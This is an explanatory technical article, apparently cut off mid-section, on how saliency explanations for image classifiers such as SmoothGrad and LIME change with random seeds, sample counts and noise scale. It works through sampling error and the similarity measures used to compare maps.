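# How saliency explanations change with their random seeds, sample counts and noise scale

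## What a saliency map is and which settings it depends on

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as 0.53 for "match stick". A saliency map is a heatmap of the same picture that gives each pixel or region a score for its contribution to one of those probabilities. People use these maps to find out what a network relies on, for example whether a network that reads breast X-rays responds to the tumour, or whether an object recogniser has picked up a bias from its training photographs. Saliency maps are also called "sensitivity maps" and "attribution maps", and *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) groups all three together.

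A saliency map is a heatmap that the user computes with a method separate from the classifier. Most of these methods have settings, such as a random seed, a number of samples, an amount of noise or a number of image regions. Changing a setting may change the heatmap even when the classifier and the picture stay the same, and how to interpret that change depends on the setting.

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM* (hereafter "the SAM study"), write the map as the output of a function, *a* = *A*(*f*, *x*, *H*), where *f* is the classifier, *x* is the image and *H* is the list of settings. The classifier turns a colour image of *d* × *d* pixels into a probability for the class under explanation. The map *a* is a *d* × *d* grid of scores between −1 and 1, positive where a pixel counts for the class and negative where it counts against it. For most methods, the researchers get this range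 by dividing each map by its largest absolute score, so the scores compare pixels within one map but do not measure absolute strength. The seed belongs in *H* because, unless it is fixed, *A* can return a different map on each run even when the classifier, image and other settings stay the same.

### Four methods and their settings

The plain gradient is the simplest choice for *A*. It is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel value, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. It uses no random numbers and, in principle, has no settings, but drawing the map still requires some choices. Smilkov and colleagues had to decide whether to show signed or absolute values, and they capped the values at about the 99th percentile because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

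Gradient maps of ordinary networks look noisy. To see why, Smilkov and colleagues measured the derivative at one pixel along a short line between two images that no human could tell apart. The derivative varied widely along the line, even though the network classified every image on it correctly. To reduce the noise in the maps, their method, SmoothGrad, makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise to each and averages their gradients. This adds three settings, which are the noise scale σ (the standard deviation of the added noise), the sample count *N* (the number of noisy copies) and the random seed.

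LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to the network's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and grey out random subsets of them. They record the classifier's probability for each masked copy and fit a linear model to predict it from the superpixels present. The model's coefficients are the scores. LIME has a seed and a sample count too, and a longer list of other settings: the number of superpixels, the algorithm that draws them, the value that fills a masked superpixel (grey, black, a blur or the local average), and the kernel width, which sets how quickly a masked copy's weight in the fit falls as the copy differs more from the original.

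An older method, the sliding patch, moves a grey square across the image and records how far the probability drops at each position. Its main setting is the size of the square, and it uses no random numbers.

### The target and the sampling error

SmoothGrad and LIME both draw samples because computing their targets exactly would take too much computation. SmoothGrad estimates the average gradient over every possible noise pattern. LIME estimates the best linear fit over every possible mask, and an image with 50 superpixels has 2⁵⁰ masks, or more than 10¹⁵. The target is the map that a method would return with unlimited samples at given settings. The sampling error is the difference between the target and the map computed from finitely many samples. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) formally makes the same distinction for LIME by defining the scores by an expectation over all masks and treating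 LIME's output as an estimate of them from *n* samples.

Consider an image with a single pixel of value 0.1, and let the class score be *f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*), the ReLU function that many image networks use as a building block. The plain gradient there is 1. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies, which are 1 for copies that stay above zero and 0 for copies that fall below, so its target is the probability of staying above zero. That probability is 0.84 at a noise scale of 0.1 and 0.69 at a noise scale of 0.2. At the smaller noise scale, a run with 50 samples typically misses 0.84 by about 0.05, and a run with 800 samples misses it by about 0.013. A different seed changes the error and more samples tend to reduce it, but neither moves the target to 0.69, the correct value at the larger noise scale.

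Polls work the same way. If a pollster asks two groups of a thousand people the same question, the two percentages will differ slightly, and larger samples bring them closer together. Rewording the question may also change the percentage, but polling the entire country would not reverse that change. For a saliency map, the seed corresponds to which people are polled, the sample count to how many are polled, and the other settings to how the question is worded.

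| Method | Settings that change only the sampling error | Settings that change the target |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | none | none |
| SmoothGrad | seed, sample count | noise scale |
| LIME | seed, sample count | superpixel count and algorithm, kernel width, fill-in value |
| Sliding patch | none (no random numbers) | patch size, step between positions, fill-in value |

In SmoothGrad, the target depends on the noise scale σ. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the average of the signed gradients is the gradient of a blurred classifier, whose output at each image is the mean output of *f* over that image's noisy neighbours. This identity fails for versions that average the absolute values of the gradients. Changing σ changes the blurred classifier, and as σ shrinks to zero, the target becomes the plain gradient of *f*. In LIME, changing the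 number of superpixels changes which image regions receive scores.

A target can also change when no sampling is involved. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, at the point (1, 1). They explain it with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a straight line from a reference point to the input. From the reference (0, 0), each input gets a score of ½. From the reference (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both results are correct, because the first divides up the rise in *f* from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the second divides up the rise from (1, 0) to (1, 1), where only *x*₂ changes.

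The table slightly oversimplifies, because settings that move the target usually affect the sampling error as well. In the one-pixel example, doubling the noise scale raises the typical sampling error at 50 samples from 0.05 to about 0.065, so two maps at different noise scales differ partly because their targets differ and partly because each has its own sampling error. The kernel width in LIME affects sampling error much more strongly, because a narrow kernel gives most masked copies almost no weight and the fit then converges slowly.

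The sample count in LIME causes the other complication. The usual software adds a penalty that pulls every score towards zero, and Tan and colleagues point out that the software sets the penalty's strength to a constant divided by the number of samples. Using few samples therefore shrinks the scores as well as making them vary more between seeds. The target as defined here does not change, since the penalty vanishes with unlimited samples. But part of the gap between the scores and the target is now the same for every seed, so comparing seeds alone will not reveal it.

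### Three other tests

A test of settings varies *H* while holding *f* and *x* fixed. At least three other tests of saliency maps vary something else, but researchers often use the same words, "stability" and "robustness", for all of them.

In one of them, the tester changes the image *x* slightly and measures how much the map changes. A common measure is the largest change in the map for any image within a set distance of the original. Sarpong and Commey review ways to alter an image almost imperceptibly that leave a network's prediction nearly intact but substantially change a gradient map. Finding such an alteration takes a deliberate search, whereas a user changes the seed just by running the program again.

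Another test, proposed by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, changes *f* by overwriting the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer. The map should change in this test, because one that stays the same cannot reveal much about the network. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports results of this test on two image networks, VGG-16 and the transformer ViT-B/16. For LIME and its close relative KernelSHAP, the maps before and after full randomisation ranked the pixels quite differently, but the layout of their edges still correlated at about 0.86. This is because LIME computes its superpixels from the image, so their outlines stay the same whatever the network's weights are. Stability under changed settings can also come from the image alone. A plain edge detector that ignored the classifier would return the same map for every seed, but that would not make the map a good explanation.

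The remaining test also changes *f*, but by retraining the network from a different seed. Training starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs produce different networks, whose maps can differ. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) retrained its ResNet50 and InceptionV3 models with several seeds and found that correlations between the region scores of different models stayed largely stable from run to run. Changing the training seed changes the network, and two networks may really rely on different parts of the image, whereas changing the seed in *H* changes only which samples the explanation draws from the same network.

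### What adversarial training is

Tests of a saliency map's settings give different results on different classifiers. The SAM study used two standard classifiers, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and an adversarially trained version of each.

An adversarial example is an image with a change that a person would hardly notice, computed to make the classifier mislabel the image. In adversarial training, the network learns from such images. Each step searches for the small change that most increases the network's error on the current images, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the changed images correctly. A classifier trained this way is called robust, because small pixel changes no longer easily alter its output. A standard classifier is trained only on clean images.

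For their robust GoogLeNet, Bansal and colleagues let the search take seven steps per image, with a limit of 3 on the total change (the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes). In a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels with values between 0 and 1, a change of this size, spread evenly, alters each value by less than 0.01. The robust models were much less accurate than the standard ones. GoogLeNet fell from 68.9 to 50.9 per cent correct on the ImageNet validation images, and the robust ResNet-50, which the researchers took from earlier work, scored 56.3 per cent against 75.6 for the standard one.

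Robust classifiers can be expected to give steadier gradient maps, because the gradient measures how the output reacts to tiny pixel changes and adversarial training suppresses that reaction. Smilkov and colleagues had already found that training networks on images with ordinary random noise, a weaker treatment than adversarial training, also gave cleaner gradient maps. The argument does not apply to LIME or the sliding patch, because both blot out whole regions, a far larger change than any that the training covered.

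### Where the question came from

The inventors of these methods chose the settings by judgement. Smilkov and colleagues said they judged maps by eye because there was no agreed way to measure a map's quality. Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values seemed to balance sharpness against the structure of the image, and they saw little further change beyond 50 samples. They added that the best noise level depends on the image. Ribeiro and colleagues discussed this less. They described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise", reasoning that the fit gives distant samples less weight. Seven years later, Tan and colleagues traced LIME's instability across seeds to those same weights.

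Some later work examined single settings. For example, *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) is a case study, using biological images, of how the choice of superpixel algorithm affects LIME's explanations. The SAM study came a few months later and described itself as the first systematic study of how explanations respond to their settings. The claim is plausible if the stress is on "systematic", because the study covers seven methods, several settings and 1,735 images that all four of its classifiers label correctly. Its numbers apply to the networks it tested, which are convolutional designs from the mid-2010s.

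Bansal and colleagues argue that an explanation should be reproducible and should not depend on arbitrary choices, and they count every kind of dependence as sensitivity. This is hard to dispute for the seed but less obvious for the noise scale, σ. They write that σ ideally should not change the map, but changing σ changes the blurred classifier being explained, and it would be odd if the map never changed with it. Sarpong and Commey take the opposite view of a related setting, the reference point of integrated gradients. They say that dependence on it is correct behaviour and becomes a fault only when researchers leave their choice unstated or present the map as the one true map. Their checklist for published studies accordingly includes items for the choices that determine what the map explains, such as the reference point and the way of perturbing the image, and a separate item for the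 sampling error, which covers the number of samples, the seeds and an estimate of the variance.

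## How a method is tested by varying its settings

A test of settings follows these steps:

1. Choose a classifier, an image and the class to explain.
2. Compute a reference map, usually at the default settings.
3. Change one setting, leave the others as they are, and compute the map again.
4. Score how alike the two maps are.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every value in a chosen range, and average the scores for that image.
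6. Do the same for many images and average again.

The test produces one average similarity score for each setting and classifier. For example, Bansal and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.59 between LIME maps from different seeds on the standard GoogLeNet, where identical maps would score 1. Whether 0.59 is low depends on the similarity measure and on what the tester compares it with.

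Researchers recognise this test as a way to evaluate explanations, but few have proposed metrics for it. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorted the evaluation metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. The group for hyperparameter sensitivity has six publications, including the SAM study, and the group for repeated runs at unchanged settings has eleven. By comparison, 75 publications propose metrics that alter either the features an explanation marks as important or those it marks as unimportant, and record how the prediction changes. The review counted original proposals and not later uses, so these figures do not measure how often researchers run each test.

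### The design of the SAM study

Bansal and colleagues drew their 1,735 images at random from the 50,000 in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 classes. They kept only images that all four classifiers label correctly, so every map in the study explains a correct prediction. This also makes the sample fairly easy, because the weakest classifier mislabels about half of the validation set.

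Two of the study's seven methods, the plain gradient and the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, have no settings to vary. The table lists the comparisons for four of the others. One of these, Meaningful Perturbation, searches step by step for a small area of the image that lowers the class probability when blurred. Its seed determines where the search starts.

| Method | Setting | Reference value | Values compared with it |
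|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | sample count | 50 | 100, 200, 500, 800 |
| SmoothGrad | noise scale | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3 |
| LIME | seed | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| LIME | sample count | 500 | 1,000 |
| Sliding patch | patch side, wide range | 29 pixels | 5, 17, 41, 53 |
| Sliding patch | patch side, narrow range | 53 pixels | 52, 54 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | seed | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | blur radius | 10 | 5, 30 |
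| Meaningful Perturbation | search steps | 300 | 10, 150, 450 |

For the seventh method, integrated gradients, the researchers varied the number of trials but compared the resulting maps with those of the robust classifier rather than with a reference map from the same classifier. They also varied the number of superpixels in LIME and reported the effect on accuracy scores.

The size of an effect depends on the range of values tested. For the sliding patch on the standard GoogLeNet, the average likeness between maps was 0.92 when the patch size changed by one pixel and 0.62 when it varied from 5 to 53 pixels. That wider change has no common scale with, for example, a change in σ from 0.1 to 0.3, so a finding that maps are more sensitive to one setting than another holds only for the ranges tested.

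### One reference map or all pairs

Each row of the table compares new maps with a single reference map. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) instead compares every run with every other run, using LIME on images of documents. The superpixels stay fixed, each of *R* runs draws its own random masks, and the consistency score is the average rank correlation over all *R*(*R* − 1)/2 pairs of runs. Five runs give ten pairs, compared with four if one run serves as the reference.

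The reference map has sampling error, which enters every comparison. If seed 0 gives an unusual map for some image, all four scores for that image will be low. Adding a hundred seeds does not help, because the tester still compares each new map with the unusual one. In the all-pairs design every run counts equally, so the average varies less as the number of runs grows. The ten pairs are not ten independent measurements, though, since each run appears in four of them. The difference between the designs is small for an average over 1,735 images, because unusually low scores for some images offset unusually high scores for others, but it matters to someone who wants to know whether the map of one particular X-ray is stable.

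In a test of sample counts, the choice of reference affects the result even after averaging over many images. Suppose SmoothGrad draws fresh noise for each map, and let *v* be the variance of the gradient at some pixel across noisy copies. Before any rescaling, the expected squared difference between maps from *N*₁ and *N*₂ samples is *v*(1/*N*₁ + 1/*N*₂). With a 50-sample reference, this is 0.030*v* for a 100-sample map and 0.021*v* for an 800-sample map, and 0.020*v* of each is the reference's own error. If the maps share a seed and the longer run extends the shorter one, the plus sign becomes a minus. The expected differences are then 0.010*v* and 0.019*v*, so the 800-sample map is further from the reference than the 100-sample map.

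In both cases the comparison measures how far a run of 50 samples is from longer runs, not whether long runs agree with each other. Two independent runs of 800 samples would differ by only 0.0025*v*.

When a setting changes what a method estimates, comparing each value only with one in the middle of the range leaves out the comparison between the two ends of the range. Bansal and colleagues compared patches of 5 and 53 pixels with a patch of 29 pixels, but not with each other.

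### Measures that compare rankings

The SAM study scores each pair of maps by Spearman correlation, SSIM and a correlation of edge features. Later studies also measure how closely two rankings agree at the top.

Spearman correlation compares the order of the scores and ignores their size. The tester replaces the scores in each map with ranks and correlates the ranks. For *n* regions without ties, the correlation equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a region's two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed orders.

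Suppose five regions rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 under one seed and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 under another. Four regions move by one place, so Σ*d*² is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The two seeds give different answers about which region is most important, despite this high correlation.

The top-*k* Jaccard overlap divides the number of regions that appear in both top-*k* lists by the number that appear in either. In the example, the top-2 overlap is 1, because both lists hold the same two regions, and the top-1 overlap is 0. The measure ignores the order within the lists and everything below them. It is also coarse, because with *k* = 3 it can only be 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. For this reason, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also uses rank-biased overlap, which averages the fraction the two lists share at every depth, with the most weight on the top. The table applies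 these measures to the example and to each of its two swaps alone.

| Change in the order of five regions | Spearman | Top-1 overlap | Top-2 overlap | Top-4 overlap | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second swap | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Fourth and fifth swap | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| Both swaps | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.77 |

Spearman correlation counts a swap at the top of the ranking the same as a swap at the bottom. This is a bigger problem on a map of pixels. A 224 × 224 map has 50,176 ranks, and if most of the pixels have scores near zero, their order is largely noise. The correlation can then be low even though the bright area has not moved. In LIME maps, all pixels of a superpixel share one score, so a correlation over pixels counts a large superpixel more heavily than a small one. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* avoids this by correlating the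 scores of regions.

Kendall's W measures how well the rankings from any number of runs agree. The tester adds up each region's ranks over all runs and divides the spread of these totals by the largest spread possible. W is 1 when every run gives the same order and 0 when all the totals are equal. For the two seeds in the example it is 0.9, higher than the Spearman correlation of 0.8 for the same data. With *m* runs and no ties, the average Spearman correlation over all pairs of runs is (*m*W − 1)/(*m* − 1). For unrelated rankings, W therefore averages 1/*m* rather than 0. This is 0.5 for two runs and 0.1 for ten.

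*Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports W for ten LIME runs on each of 100 images, with the superpixels fixed. The mean was 0.889, which corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.88. Two variants of LIME that fill the masked regions with realistic image content scored 0.852 and 0.723. These figures cover only the ten superpixels with the largest average weight over the runs, so they leave out weaker superpixels that enter the top ten in only some runs.

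### SSIM and the scaling of maps

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review, describes SSIM as a common choice for images. SSIM moves a small window across both maps, compares the average level, the contrast and the pattern inside the window, and averages the results. The score for one window is

(2*μ*₁*μ*₂ + *c*₁)(2*s*₁₂ + *c*₂) / ((*μ*₁² + *μ*₂² + *c*₁)(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + *c*₂)),

where *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ are the two means, *s*₁² and *s*₂² the variances and *s*₁₂ the covariance. The constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ keep the fraction from blowing up when the other terms are close to zero. For maps that run from −1 to 1, the usual value of *c*₂ is 0.0036.

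Where both maps are nearly flat, the constants in the SSIM formula dominate and the score approaches 1. For example, two windows of unrelated zero-mean noise score about 0.04 when the noise's standard deviation is 0.2, but about 0.82 when it is 0.02, even though the noise is still unrelated. Large empty areas therefore raise the SSIM of two maps.

Scaling the maps can produce such flat areas. Bansal and colleagues divide each map by its largest absolute score, so if one pixel in a SmoothGrad map is ten times stronger than any other, it gets a score of 1 and every other pixel gets at most 0.1. If both maps have such a pixel, the rest of each map is nearly flat and SSIM is high whatever the pattern. If only one map has it, SSIM drops even when the rest of the pattern is identical. For example, a window with the same pattern in both maps, but a standard deviation of 0.2 in one and 0.02 in the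 other, scores 0.26. Spearman correlation is unaffected, because dividing a whole map by one number doesn't change the order of its scores. Capping the extreme pixels before scaling, as Smilkov and colleagues did for display, would reduce the problem for SSIM.

The same SSIM value can also mean different things for different methods. In one example from the SAM study, the gradient-times-input maps of the standard and the robust ResNet-50 had an SSIM of 0.79, although they explain two different classifiers. Plain gradient maps of the same two classifiers had an average SSIM of only 0.24 over the dataset. So a score of 0.79 between two seeds could be poor for one method and good for another.

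### Why edge features flatter LIME

The third measure in the SAM study is the correlation of histogram-of-gradient (HOG) features. The gradients here are changes in brightness across the heatmap, not the gradients of the classifier. The software divides each map into small cells, records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell, and correlates the two lists of numbers. HOG features capture outlines but not areas of uniform brightness.

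Each superpixel in a LIME map has uniform brightness, so the map's only outlines are the superpixel borders. These borders stay in the same place when the seed changes, as they do when a tester randomises the network's weights. Suppose two neighbouring superpixels score 0.8 and 0.2 under one seed and 0.2 and 0.8 under another. The scores on either side of the border still differ by 0.6, but in the opposite direction. HOG software usually treats a step up and a step down in brightness as the same direction, so the features along this border are identical in both maps.

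Bansal and colleagues found that LIME maps from different seeds had high HOG correlations, while the other scores were well below 1. They suggest that the fixed superpixels explain the difference, and the example makes this convincing. So a high HOG score is weak evidence that LIME's maps are stable.

A test that varies a method's settings therefore has settings that the tester must choose. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) notes that researchers have found the same for weight-randomisation tests, whose results depend on how the tester scales the maps and which similarity measure they use.

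### What to compare a score with

Dembinsky and colleagues observe that few evaluation metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation, and advise comparing explanations with random or naive ones. Three studies from 2026 include this kind of comparison in their tests. All three use tabular data, in which each case is a row of named features such as age or income. Only their designs, not their numerical results, can be applied to images.

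Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, used a random explainer as the baseline. They ran each method 50 times on each of 50 rows from four datasets, used the 50 scores for each feature to estimate their distribution, and measured how much the distributions of different features overlap. If two features have well-separated distributions, almost every run puts them in the same order. The study's measure, *k*-stability, is the largest *k* for which the distributions of any two of the top *k* features are at least 0.9 apart, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. For two bell curves of equal width, a distance of 0.9 requires the means to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart. If the two scores vary independently, about 3 per cent of runs then reverse their order.

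A method's result can look respectable and still be no better than a random explainer's. With a random forest as the classifier, LIME's *k* was never below the random explainer's, but on one dataset the two tied for 20 per cent of the rows. For those rows, the reliable top section of LIME's ranking was no longer than that of random numbers. DiCE, a method based on altered inputs that change the prediction, tied with the random explainer on 82 per cent of the rows in another dataset. SHAP, which gives each feature its average effect on the output over all subsets of the other features, mostly did better than LIME.

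Fifty runs may be more than the measure needs, because five gave similar distances between features on most of the datasets. Conti and colleagues found, in synthetic data, that *k* falls as more features share the same range of importance. A LIME map with 50 superpixels has many more features than a table with eight columns, so we should expect low values of *k* on images. A high *k* does not mean an explanation is correct, because a method that always returned the same arbitrary but distinct scores would reach the maximum.

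Hwang and colleagues compared the effects of retraining the classifier and rerunning the explanation. Their dual-seed protocol uses a model seed, which controls the training, and an explainer seed, which controls the rows of data that SHAP draws to fill in absent features. They varied each seed over five runs while holding the other fixed, and compared all ten pairs of runs for every case. The model seed generally caused more disagreement on two small datasets, with 392 and 988 rows, while the explainer seed caused more on two datasets of about 45,000 rows. More training data may make retrained classifiers more alike, which would leave the explanation's sampling as the larger source of disagreement.

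The separation is incomplete because SHAP also samples subsets of features, and the explainer seed does not reliably control that sampling. The protocol is also slow. One run over 9,000 cases took about 24 hours on a data-centre GPU, and each further run takes about as long.

Hwang and colleagues also found that explanations generally varied more between runs when the classifier was uncertain, although on one large dataset explanations of confident predictions were less stable for several classifiers. If the general pattern holds for images, the SAM study's maps probably look somewhat steadier than they would on the full validation set, because the study used only correctly labelled images.

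Conti and colleagues got practically identical SHAP scores on every run for a diabetes dataset, whereas Hwang and colleagues found changes among the top three features on diabetes data. This is probably because Hwang and colleagues drew 100 new background rows for each run, while Conti and colleagues appear to have kept the background fixed. Eight features have only 256 subsets, few enough to evaluate them all, so nothing random remains once the background is fixed. A report that maps are stable "across seeds" is therefore informative only if readers know which random choices the seed controls.

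*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) varies the model's seed in a study of images. The study trained networks to predict people's judgements of image authenticity, using ten seeds for each architecture. The LIME maps from an architecture's ten versions correlated at about 0.85 on average. Repeating LIME on a single network would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from LIME's random masks and how much from the networks.

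In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) uses such repeated runs to judge the size of other effects. Patel trained a random forest on census data to predict high incomes, froze it, and then rounded each person's age to one of 3, 5 or 10 values, chosen in two different ways, to test how much this changes the scores that KernelSHAP and LIME give to age. These scores also change when only the seed changes. Patel calls the typical size of that change the seed-noise floor and measured it by comparing scores from the unrounded data across all pairs of seeds.

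For KernelSHAP, the effect of rounding was 2.4 to 59 times the floor, the difference between two runs on unchanged data, across all six conditions. For LIME, the effect exceeded the floor in two conditions, was smaller in three, and was indistinguishable from it in one. Without the floor for comparison, all six LIME results would have looked like effects of rounding. When the effect is below the floor, a user who compares two single runs with different seeds could not detect it. Rounding may still have had an effect in those conditions, because Patel compared the rounded and unrounded data at the same seed, which cancels much of the noise.

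A test that reports only ranks or only magnitudes can miss a large change. In Patel's results, the median Spearman correlation between the rankings before and after rounding never fell below 0.979, and the median top-3 overlap was 1 throughout, even where KernelSHAP's score for age had moved by 59 times its floor. On Hwang and colleagues' largest credit dataset, the straight-line distance between two sets of SHAP scores almost never exceeded their threshold, but for one neural network the top feature differed in 43 per cent of run pairs.

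The seed-noise floor, the typical difference between two runs that differ only in their seed, is a suitable baseline for judging the effect of any setting that moves the target. In the one-pixel example, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers SmoothGrad's target by 0.15, from 0.84 to 0.69. Two runs of 50 samples at σ = 0.1 typically differ by about 0.07, so the change is roughly twice the floor. With 800 samples the floor drops to 0.018, and the same change is about eight times the floor. Because this ratio depends on the sample count as well as the setting, a study that reports the ratio needs to report both. Bansal and colleagues varied SmoothGrad's σ and sample count but did not rerun the method with a new seed at unchanged settings, so an unknown part of the change they measured between noise scales is sampling error.

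## SmoothGrad under different seeds and sample counts

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of one image. Smilkov and colleagues define its map for a class as

*M̂*(*x*) = (1/*N*) Σ *M*(*x* + *ε*ᵢ), summed over *i* = 1 to *N*,

where *M*(*x*) is the plain gradient of the class score at image *x*, and each *ε*ᵢ is a separate noise pattern of normally distributed values with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The program works as follows:

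1. Draw a noise pattern, with one random number for every colour value in the image.
2. Add it to the image, run the classifier on the result and compute the gradient of the class score.
3. Repeat these two steps with fresh noise until there are *N* gradients.
4. Average the gradients.

Each sample needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, so 800 samples take about 16 times as much computation as 50. MONAI, a medical imaging library, uses 25 samples by default, while the example in the documentation of Xplique, a library of explanation methods, uses 50.

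The seed determines all *N* noise patterns. A user who does not set it gets a new map on every run, which can look like a bug. In *Feature visualization not repeateable using torchcam for a CNN classifier*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user asked why maps from a related method, SmoothGradCAM++, kept changing. A reply attributed the changes to the random noise added to the input and recommended setting a fixed seed. Fixing the seed makes the map repeatable but no more accurate, because every run then has the same sampling error.

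### How fast the sampling error shrinks

Let *v* again be the variance of the gradient at one pixel across noisy copies. The variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of *N* gradients has variance *Nv*. Dividing the sum by *N* divides its variance by *N*², which leaves *v*/*N*. The typical sampling error is the square root, √(*v*/*N*).

SmoothGrad's sampling error shrinks as 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of noisy samples. Doubling the samples from 50 to 100 removes only 29 per cent of the error. Using 800 leaves a quarter of the error at 50 samples, and reducing it to a tenth takes 5,000. The rule applies to each pixel separately, whether or not its gradients follow a bell curve or neighbouring pixels have similar errors. But the gradients vary more under noise at some pixels and in some images than in others, so no single sample count gives the same accuracy everywhere.

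### How closely two maps should correlate

The same argument predicts how alike two whole maps will be. Let *S*² be the variance of the target scores across the pixels of the image, which measures how strong the real pattern is. Let *V* be the variance of a single sample, averaged over the pixels. A map from *n* samples is the target plus an error of variance *V*/*n*, so its scores vary across the image by about *S*² + *V*/*n*. If a second map uses *m* fresh samples, its error is unrelated to the first one. All that the two maps share is the target, and their covariance is about *S*². Their expected correlation is then approximately

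*r* = *S*² / √((*S*² + *V*/*n*)(*S*² + *V*/*m*)).

This is the ordinary Pearson correlation of the signed scores. Dividing either map by its largest score does not affect it.

Suppose, for illustration, that *V* is 50 times *S*². At 50 samples, the error then varies as much across the image as the target does, and two maps from different seeds correlate at 0.50. A 50-sample map and an 800-sample map correlate at about 0.69. The 50-sample map would correlate at only 0.71 with the target itself, because of the error in that map. Two 800-sample maps would correlate at 0.94.

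If every map uses fresh noise, comparing a 50-sample map with longer runs makes SmoothGrad look steadier than comparing two 50-sample maps from different seeds. The second comparison is closer to what happens when two people explain the same prediction at the default settings. With MONAI's default of 25 samples, the same ratio gives a correlation of 0.33 between maps from different seeds.

Users can estimate the ratio for their own image by running SmoothGrad twice with the same sample count and different seeds. If the two maps correlate at *r*, then *V*/*S*² is about *N*(1 − *r*)/*r*, and each map correlates with the target at about √*r*. In the example, raising the correlation between seeds from 0.50 to 0.90 would take 450 samples per map, and reaching 0.99 would take 4,950. Psychologists use the same relation, the Spearman–Brown formula, to predict how much more reliable a test becomes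 when they add questions.

### When the longer run repeats the shorter run's noise

The formula assumes that the two maps use different noise patterns. If the maps use the same seed and the longer run extends the shorter one, they share part of their error as well as the target.

The shared part adds *V*/*m* to the covariance, where *m* is the length of the longer run. The expected correlation becomes

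*r* = √((*S*² + *V*/*m*) / (*S*² + *V*/*n*)).

The table compares a 50-sample map with longer runs in both cases, again with *V*/*S*² = 50.

| Samples in the second map | Correlation with fresh noise | Correlation when the first 50 patterns repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 200 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 500 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 800 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| unlimited | 0.71 | 0.71 |

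Repeating the noise raises every figure except the last. The increase is largest for the shorter runs, because half of a 100-sample map would then come from the same gradients as the 50-sample map. Repeating the noise also reverses the trend from row to row. For the same classifier, image and noise scale, the average over the four runs from 100 to 800 samples is 0.78 with repeated noise and 0.64 without it.

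This matters for the SAM study, which compared a 50-sample map with runs of exactly these lengths. Bansal and colleagues describe the noise patterns within a map as independent draws, but they don't specify in the paper or their code's README whether a longer run repeats the noise of a shorter one. The README's sliding-patch example restarts the program for each patch size. If the SmoothGrad runs work the same way and each starts from the same fixed seed, some repetition is likely, though software that draws all the noise in one block may arrange the numbers differently for blocks of different sizes. A separate score for each sample count would help settle the question, because the trend runs in opposite directions with and without repetition, but the results table gives only one average over all four counts.

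### How often the ranking is wrong

A correlation summarises the whole map, but a user may only want to know which of two pixels matters more. For example, the model *f* = max(0, *x*₁) + 0.75*x*₂ has two inputs. At *x*₁ = 0.1 with a noise scale of 0.1, the first term is the one-pixel example from earlier, with a gradient of 1 or 0 on each copy and a target of 0.84. The gradient for *x*₂ is 0.75 on every copy, so *x*₁ ranks above *x*₂ in the target.

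With ten samples, the score of *x*₁ is the number of copies that stay above zero, divided by ten. If at least eight do, *x*₁ ranks first. Otherwise, its score is at most 0.7 and *x*₂ wrongly ranks first. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of this error is about 20 per cent with ten samples, 4.5 per cent with 50 and 0.6 per cent with 100. Two users with different seeds would get opposite rankings about 32 per cent of the time with ten samples and 9 per cent of the time with 50.

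The chance of a wrong order depends on the ratio of the gap between the two targets to the sampling error. The error shrinks as 1/√*N*, so halving the gap quadruples the number of samples needed for the same confidence. If the coefficient of *x*₂ were 0.80 instead of 0.75, the user would need about five times as many samples. A map of 224 × 224 pixels has more than a billion pairs of pixels, many with nearly equal targets. No practical sample count puts every pair in the right order, but a user who needs only the few strongest regions does not need a correct order for every pair.

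### Why absolute values make the background too bright

Sampling error is as likely to raise a score in a signed map as to lower it, so the map has no systematic bias, but displaying absolute values introduces one. Smilkov and colleagues preferred absolute values for ImageNet photographs because they found the pictures clearer. This may be because a dark ball on a bright background and a bright ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign.

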